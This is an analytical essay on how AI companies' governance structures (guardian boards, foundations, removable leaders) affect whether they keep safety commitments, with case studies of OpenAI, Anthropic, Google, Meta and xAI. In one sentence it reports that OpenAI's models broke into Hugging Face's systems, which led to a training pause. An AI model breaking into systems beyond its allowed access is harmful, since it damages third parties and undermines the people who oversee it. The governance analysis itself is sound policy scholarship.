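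### Guardians who do too little or too much

Three groups of legal scholars disagree about what happens when a company gives power to people who are supposed to protect the public. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes the phrase "amoral drift" from economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way listed companies lose their social aims. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it dirtier but more profitable. Each small shareholder knows that their own choice won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Boards that fear such a bid make their companies dirtier themselves to prevent it.

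The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private, faced less of a threat from outside shareholders than from their superstakeholders. An employee who receives only a salary usually wants the company to be stable, since she could lose her job if a big risk failed, but an employee who also has shares can get rich if the risk pays off.

The argument fits what happened in 2023, though it explains less about 2026, when some employees pushed their companies towards caution. It also suggests that nobody has much reason to challenge guardians who do nothing. Anthropic's shareholders can go to court over the trust, but they are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

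Weiss shows that guardians may give in to pressure even if they care only about the public. In his example, a safety feature would add 10 to a product's value to society. The startup's investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. Closing is worth 0 to society. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the guardians release it, and society gets 5 instead of 15. If it is worth −5, they let the company close, and society loses the 5 it would have gained from the product with the feature. If it is worth −15, the product wouldn't be worth releasing even with the feature, so the threat changes nothing.

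In this example, pressure never makes the guardians release a product that does more harm than good. But Weiss assumes that the project ends if the company ends. If the staff would take the project to a competitor and release something worth −20, the guardians would rather release their own version at −15. Campbell signed the letter at OpenAI for a similar reason. Guardians at one company are therefore most likely to approve something harmful when they think others are about to release something more harmful.

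Weiss also thinks guardians have drawbacks for most startups. Investors who can't control when the company is sold will pay less for their shares, and founders may work less hard on something they could lose. OpenAI and Anthropic were famous enough to raise money anyway. He concludes that these structures are "fragile" and advises regulators to ask whom a company can't do without.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but worry more than the others that they may do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes privately. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the licence of the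 company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors had wanted to end the Israeli company's sales of the ice cream, but Unilever still controlled the brand's operations and finances, and in 2022 it gave that company what it needed to continue the sales permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also defeated their own purpose. They put OpenAI's 2023 board in the same category. That board nearly wiped out the investors, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left for companies that could compete with OpenAI.

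The evidence is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and they count two as failures. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. OpenAI's case fits less well than they suggest, since WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to lost trust, not product safety. Fried and Reiter write mostly about the risk to investors, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors can't remove.

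The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have something in common with the problem that *Amoral Drift* and Weiss describe. Ben & Jerry's directors made a decision that Unilever could undo, and OpenAI's directors made one that employees and Microsoft could undo. In both cases the guardians had legal power but not effective power, and they did the most damage by using their legal power without realizing this. Better information about how others would react might have prevented both the boycott and the dismissal, or at least led the guardians to prepare for them.

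Fried and Reiter's preferred protection is a "kill switch" like Anthropic's failsafe, which would let a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They expect investors not to use it if humanity is really in danger. That seems optimistic, because the dispute would probably be over whether the danger was real, and investors would have a large financial stake in the answer. A safer version would let investors remove guardians for pursuing causes unrelated to AI, but not for delaying a model on safety grounds.

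Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's guardians to do too little in the near future rather than too much. The directors who took over after 2023 were presumably chosen because they would behave differently from their predecessors, and if they stopped a project, engineers could take it to another company. All three works agree on this point.

### What foundation-owned companies show

Charities and foundations have controlled large companies for decades, so guardians can last. According to Fried and Reiter, a trust that supports a school has about 80 percent of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and appoints all its directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the shares but has no control, because a separate trust has 93 percent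 of the votes.

*Amoral Drift* reports that researchers have found companies controlled by foundations to be fairly profitable. These companies seem to do well when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but think of themselves as owners. OpenAI doesn't keep much distance, since mostly the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but they serve one-year terms and several have already left, so according to the chapter, they are unlikely to come to feel like owners.

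However, Hershey and Novo Nordisk offer little evidence about whether a foundation would give up profit for safety. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep the school funded and would breach it by appointing directors who put other aims first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation wants to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research and other good causes, and it needs the company's profits for most of this. Fried and Reiter conclude that both foundations want much the same thing as other shareholders. Bosch has no outside investors who could disagree with its foundation.

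These companies show that a foundation can protect managers from takeovers and impatient shareholders for a very long time. That protection would help a chief executive who wanted to delay releasing a model, but it wouldn't make a reluctant one do so. A better test would be a case where a foundation made its company give up a profitable product because it endangered the public, and kept the company from reversing the decision.

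The OpenAI Foundation differs from Hershey's trust because its formal duty is to its mission. But it plans to fund its charitable work from a stake in OpenAI, much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter point out that its directors can send this money to causes they favour, which gives them a reason to want more of it. If they come to see the Foundation mainly as a source of grants, it could behave like the Novo Nordisk Foundation despite its different legal purpose.

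### How easier removal can weaken a promise

A chief executive can also lose her job for keeping a safety promise. Suppose she has a chance *p* of dismissal if she breaks the promise and a chance *q* if she keeps it. If the job is worth *L* to her and breaking the promise would gain her *G*, she will keep it if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* ≥ *G*

Suppose the job is worth 100, *p* is 30 percent and *q* is 10 percent. Fear of dismissal then gives her a reason worth 20 to keep the promise. If the company makes dismissal easier and both chances double, it rises to 40. But if her directors dislike delays, *p* might be 10 percent and *q* 30 percent. She then has a reason worth 20 to break the promise, and doubling both chances raises it to 40. Making a leader easier to remove gives her more reason to do whatever the people who can remove her already want.

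For Zuckerberg and Musk, both chances are close to zero. Whether they keep a safety promise depends almost entirely on *G*, which could be negative if they personally want to keep the promise.

Insecure leaders also have less reason to care about their reputations. Suppose a chief executive would gain 20 immediately by breaking a promise, or 3 a year for as long as she stays in office by keeping it. If she has a 5 percent chance of losing her job each year, she can expect to stay for 20 years and gain 60 by keeping the promise. If the chance is 25 percent, she can expect to stay for four years and gain only 12, so she breaks it. The kings North and Weingast describe also broke promises when war threatened their survival.

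Frequent changes of leader can also weaken a promise, because a new chief executive may not feel bound by what the last one said. And an insecure leader has more reason to hide bad test results, which makes a breach harder to detect. A leader's job should therefore be secure while she keeps the promise, but she should risk removal if she breaks it.

After 1688, England's king could no longer dismiss judges for unwelcome judgments, but they could still lose their posts for a crime or by a vote of both houses of Parliament. An AI company could similarly require two-thirds of its directors to dismiss a chief executive in ordinary disputes, as OpenAI reportedly does, but let a simple majority do it if an independent auditor found that she had broken a published safety commitment. She could then delay a model without worrying about a few impatient directors. But she would also have a strong reason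 to keep the commitment vague and to influence the choice of auditor.

### Other ways to bind a company

A company can also make its promises harder to change. Most safety policies are the company's own documents, so the people who might want to break a promise can usually rewrite it first. For instance, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would no longer pause work on dangerous models if a competitor had released a comparable one. After 1688, by contrast, England's king needed Parliament's agreement to change the terms of a loan. This still allowed changes in an emergency.

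An outside body could have a similar veto over changes to an AI company's safety policy. The OpenAI Foundation already has one over changes to the company's mission. A drawback is that safety tests go out of date quickly, and a cautious outsider might insist on keeping a useless one. The veto would be easier to justify if it covered only changes that weakened the policy.

If a company publicly says in advance which test result will make it stop, employees and journalists can also notice when it doesn't. But the company normally runs the test and interprets the result itself, so a chief executive who doesn't want to stop can choose an easier test or conclude that the model is just below the threshold.

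Independent auditors can make this harder, as Parliament's right to inspect the accounts made it harder for the king to misuse taxes. They need access to the models and to the people who test them, and they shouldn't depend on the chief executive for their next contract. Even then, the findings matter only if they reach someone who can stop a release, or if they embarrass the company into changing its decision.

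Companies could also tie pay to safety. *Amoral Drift* suggests giving executives and employees more shares after three years if the company meets its safety goals, and fewer if it has accidents. This would directly reduce the temptation to neglect safety, but someone has to measure safety, and a board that had stopped caring about it could set easy goals. The chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Three years may also be too short, because some dangers could take much longer to appear, but few employees would accept a job that made them wait a decade for these shares.

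Another proposal in the chapter is to borrow money on unusual terms. One kind of bond wouldn't have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would pay low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, leaving the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Either would make breaking a promise expensive for the people most tempted to do it. But lenders would have to accept poor returns for the sake of the mission, and few could do so on the scale AI companies need.

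Liability is the most direct way to deal with the fact that safety benefits outsiders. If the company in the earlier example had to pay for the $100 million of harm, it would spend $10 million to prevent that harm, even if its directors were selfish and nobody threatened the chief executive's job.

Public benefit corporation law gives victims no such claim. Fried and Reiter add that OpenAI's charter protects directors from paying damages for a badly balanced decision unless they had a personal conflict of interest. Victims who sued under other laws would have to prove that a particular model caused their losses.

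Even a strict liability law would work poorly for the worst disasters. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares, but a catastrophe could cost many times that, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If a disaster did $10 trillion of harm and the company could pay only $1 trillion, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost. *Amoral Drift* concludes that citizens who take such dangers seriously shouldn't leave them to companies' private arrangements.

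## Which safety commitments held under each structure

By late 2026, outsiders could compare some of the AI companies' safety promises with what the companies did. A kept promise is good evidence only if keeping it required a large sacrifice. It also matters whether anyone with power over the chief executive could have punished a breach. Of the two promises that required the largest sacrifices, OpenAI reportedly broke one, and Anthropic withdrew the other before it had to keep it.

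### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over the next four years. Other teams wanted the same chips, so keeping the promise would have left the company with fewer for its products and new models.

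Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept its pledge to give the team 20 percent of its computing power. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its share never came close to 20 percent. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later reported that the team received only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

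The vague wording makes the size of the breach hard to measure. Quartz noted that, according to one source, OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. The promise also covered only the computing power "secured to date" in July 2023, and OpenAI kept buying chips after that. If its computing power tripled, 5 percent of the 2023 amount would be about 1.7 percent of the new total. On the most lenient reading, 1 to 2 percent might have been roughly what OpenAI promised. But the team's leaders kept asking for more, so they probably didn't read the promise that way.

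The charity's board could have punished Sam Altman for not keeping the pledge. Sutskever was unusually well placed to raise it, since he ran the team and had a vote on the board until November 2023. But the pledge was not among the six incidents Tasha McCauley was asked about when she explained Altman's dismissal, and the board that took over afterwards is not known to have acted on it.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that more researchers had since left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI lost people it wanted to keep, but the executives who had refused to provide the chips kept their jobs.

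### OpenAI's escape clause and safety committee

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would stay more protective than the other developer's.

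A chief executive could weaken OpenAI's safeguards under this clause without breaking any promise. Directors who objected would have to show that he had ignored one of its conditions. They could easily check whether he had announced the change, but whether it increased the overall risk is a matter of judgement, and his staff would have made that assessment. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause.

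The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, has been more active and has formally requested a delay twice. OpenAI hasn't announced any order from the committee to halt a release. The committee may not have needed to give one, because a company that expects an order has good reason to agree to a request. But the public doesn't know how long either request delayed a release, if at all, and a three-month delay would be much stronger evidence of the committee's influence than a three-day delay.

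OpenAI paused training for two weeks for safety reasons in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Forlini reported in August. The delay was a real setback for a company in a close race. However, a safety commitment is supposed to make a company stop before an accident, and OpenAI paused after one. The committee's published powers also don't expressly cover training, so this is weak evidence that the committee can force a pause.

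### How Anthropic's promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

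Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place remained through several revisions of its policy. It was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), but Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed it.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had done less than it hoped. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. Meeting the strictest security standard proposed by RAND, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

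Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument is serious and resembles Weiss's point about guardians who approve a harmful product to prevent a worse one. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

One of Anthropic's directors defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change his mind when he heard the Sirens. Anthropic withdrew its promise before facing a comparable test. It says that the situation in which it would have had to pause while others continued had not yet arisen, so the promise had restricted it little. It had already gained whatever recruits and goodwill the promise had attracted.

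Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses how far the change broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He did not work at Anthropic when it made those commitments. People who join a company after it makes a promise may feel less bound by it, even when the chief executive stays the same.

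The board could have punished Dario Amodei for breaking the policy, but it could also have changed the policy. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors appointed by the trust did not yet hold a majority of the board in February 2026. They gained one in mid-April, but none of the three policy revisions that followed by July restored the promise.

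### Smaller changes to the policy

Anthropic had previously relaxed several less prominent rules when they became difficult to follow. In October 2024, it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. One set of tests also lacked the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses on its website and says they posed minimal risk. The company responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

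In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to design tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. On May 14, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Later that month, it activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic explained each change, and some explanations are convincing. A rushed test can be worse than one that is three days late. But if a company can change a rule when it is about to break it, its directors will rarely find a breach to punish.

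Anthropic kept its central promise about level 3. It introduced the safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, even though it wasn't sure its models were dangerous enough to need them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying the safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Anthropic described the cost to the company as reasonable, so the promise was moderately expensive to keep.

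Anthropic may also have created an expectation that it never wrote into the policy. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders led early investors and staff to believe the company would release only "second-best" models and leave others to advance the technology. Anthropic later described some of its own models as advancing it. Such an impression is hard to enforce, and people may honestly disagree about what they heard.

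### What Anthropic still promises

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must still delay a model in two situations. Both concern models that can replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic must delay such a model until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained if:

- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or
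- it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

In the second case, it has to match the competitors' overall safeguards before continuing.

Neither rule applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a promise to delay might matter most. Suppose four competitors are about to build such a model, and each has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that it is safe. The chance that all four can is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. A clear lead may be just as rare. Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws.

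The policy also says Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. Amodei could choose to pause in those cases, but he wouldn't break a promise by going ahead.

Anthropic has kept adjusting the threshold. In July 2026, it clarified that a model wouldn't cross the threshold merely because AI had kept progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have slowed. It said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. But the definition determines when its remaining promises to delay apply, and Anthropic has warned investors that it may reach the threshold soon. Stopping at that point would be very expensive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as presenting self-improving AI as central to the company's plans and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

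The new policy gives the trustees more power. Normally, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the trust. But if they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the decision. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a model, and it partly supports Bilanz's description of the trust as able to block important decisions. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and they must approve the reviewers.

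A determined board could remove these powers, because it only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy. But removing or ignoring the powers would give the trustees an obvious reason to replace the directors they elect. In that respect, the trustees' approval is a stronger check than the old promise to pause.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint was delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models, which it had not promised to do. It had the first of these models in February 2026 and judged them too dangerous for general release because of their skill at hacking. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released a model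 of the same class to the public on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so he could apparently have released the model in February without breaking the policy. Trustees reportedly encouraged the restricted release. If so, they were supporting a decision he was willing to make and has since defended. Their support is therefore little evidence of what they would do if he wanted to release a model and they didn't. They may still have made the delay easier for him, because a chief executive whose board answers mainly to impatient shareholders would have had more reason to worry about giving up a lead.

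Amodei included the delay in a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had compiled a list of Anthropic's retreats, including the dropped promise to pause and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary flexibility.

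Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. A company short of chips, for instance, might struggle to offer its largest model to everyone anyway. Even so, Anthropic gave up months of sales to most customers, which is better evidence of caution than any published policy.

### The Seoul commitments at Google, Meta and xAI

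In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about how they applied them.

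Publishing a framework is easy, because each company chooses its own thresholds. Google published one shortly before the Seoul summit. But after making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, it took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, and the card contained little about dangerous abilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments, which Google denied. Sundar Pichai could have disciplined Demis Hassabis over the delay, but there is no sign that he did.

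Meta published its framework in February 2025, just before the deadline. It promised to stop developing any model whose catastrophic risks it couldn't reduce. Two months later, it released its Llama 4 models for the public to download. In the accompanying model card, Meta said it had tested for risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it gave few results, so outsiders had to trust its conclusions. In July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released for download. Fear of dismissal can't explain this more cautious tone, because nobody could have voted him out.

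xAI did worst. By the February deadline, it had only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that deadline too, and finished in August 2025. In July, it had released Grok 4 without a safety report, and it published a model card the following month. Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, so a founder's stated beliefs don't guarantee even inexpensive precautions.

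Safety documents were also missing at companies whose leaders can be removed. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model wasn't one of its most advanced.

Since January 2026, these companies have had legal duties as well. A California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on the risks of new models. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine.

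Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. All three companies have now published safety frameworks, but the outside auditors promised in the White House accord haven't yet had time to show how well the companies follow them.

A law that lets the state fine a company for breaking the commitments in one document gives the company a reason to put its more ambitious promises in another. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for laws such as SB 53, and Calvin complained that it contained no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

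### The cases compared

| Company and commitment | Cost of keeping it | What happened | Who could punish a breach, and whether they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for long-term safety (2023) | High | Reportedly broken | The charity's board; no known action |
| OpenAI: adjust safeguards to a rival's only under set conditions (2025) | Depends on the rival | Apparently never used | OpenAI's board; no occasion |
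| OpenAI: let the safety committee halt releases (2025) | Possibly high | Two formal requests for a delay, no announced halt | The Foundation and the attorneys general; no known breach |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Possibly very high | Withdrawn in 2026 before it applied | The board, which approves policy changes |
| Anthropic: level 3 safeguards for more dangerous models (2023) | Moderate | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | The board; no known breach |
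| Anthropic: restricted release of Mythos (2026) | Months of a lead over rivals | Held back from February to June | Nobody, as Anthropic hadn't promised it |
| Google: Seoul commitments (2024) | Low so far | Framework on time, one model card about three weeks late | Alphabet's management; no known action |
| Meta: Seoul commitments (2024) | Low so far | Framework on time, few test results for Llama 4 | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
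| xAI: Seoul commitments (2024) | Low so far | Framework six months late, Grok 4 released without a safety report | In practice, only Musk |

### Whether removable leaders kept more promises

OpenAI and Anthropic would look worse than Meta in a simple count of broken promises, partly because they promised more. Meta, for example, couldn't break a promise to give safety researchers a fifth of its computing power because it never made one. Leaders who need support from safety-minded staff, trustees or officials may make more ambitious promises because they have more people to reassure.

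The fairest comparison uses a promise that all five companies made, to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Only xAI missed the deadline, when it had published only a draft. All three companies with removable leaders therefore kept the promise, as did Meta, one of the two whose leaders can't be removed. But if one of the five was going to be late for reasons unrelated to whether its leader could be removed, there was a 40 percent chance that it would be Meta or xAI.

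Even if Meta and xAI had both missed the deadline and the other three companies had met it, that would be weak evidence that a company's structure affects whether it keeps its commitments. If two of the five companies had missed the deadline at random, there would have been a 1 in 10 chance that they were Meta and xAI, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five.

The companies also differ in other ways that could explain their conduct. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that stressed safety, and they might have held back Mythos under any voting rules. Anthropic also had a lead, whereas xAI was founded only in 2023 and was trying to catch up, so a delay may have looked more dangerous to xAI. Laws also changed during the period, and a document that a company published voluntarily in 2025 may have been compulsory by 2026.

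Outsiders also know more about some companies than others. Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI's leaders to testify and hand over private messages, and many former OpenAI employees have spoken to journalists. A similar lawsuit against Meta or xAI might have uncovered broken promises there. Vague promises also distort the comparison, since a company that promises only to be careful can claim it kept its promise whatever happens.

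Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the trust's directors had a majority, and restricted Mythos around the time they gained one. This timing is weak evidence that the trust made the company more cautious, because Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public for about two months by April, and it didn't restore the promise after the trust's directors gained their majority. Zuckerberg could not be removed at any point, yet he became more cautious about releasing models for anyone to download.

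The record therefore offers little evidence that leaders keep more safety promises because someone can dismiss them. Companies with removable leaders were slightly better at publishing documents on time. When a promise seemed likely to become expensive, OpenAI's leaders reportedly ignored it and Anthropic's leaders changed it, and neither board is known to have punished them.

### Whether any leader has lost office

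None of these companies has dismissed its leader for breaking a safety promise. OpenAI came closest in November 2023, when its directors dismissed Altman. His statements about safety reviews were among their complaints, but the dismissal was mainly about trust and didn't last. Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind in 2026, apparently by choice, and nobody has linked this to the late model card.

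OpenAI's pledge of computing power counts against one possible explanation for the lack of dismissals, which is that leaders kept their promises because they feared removal. If the reports are right, OpenAI's leaders broke this specific public promise for months and the team's own leaders knew about it, yet Altman stayed in charge and it was Sutskever and Leike who left.
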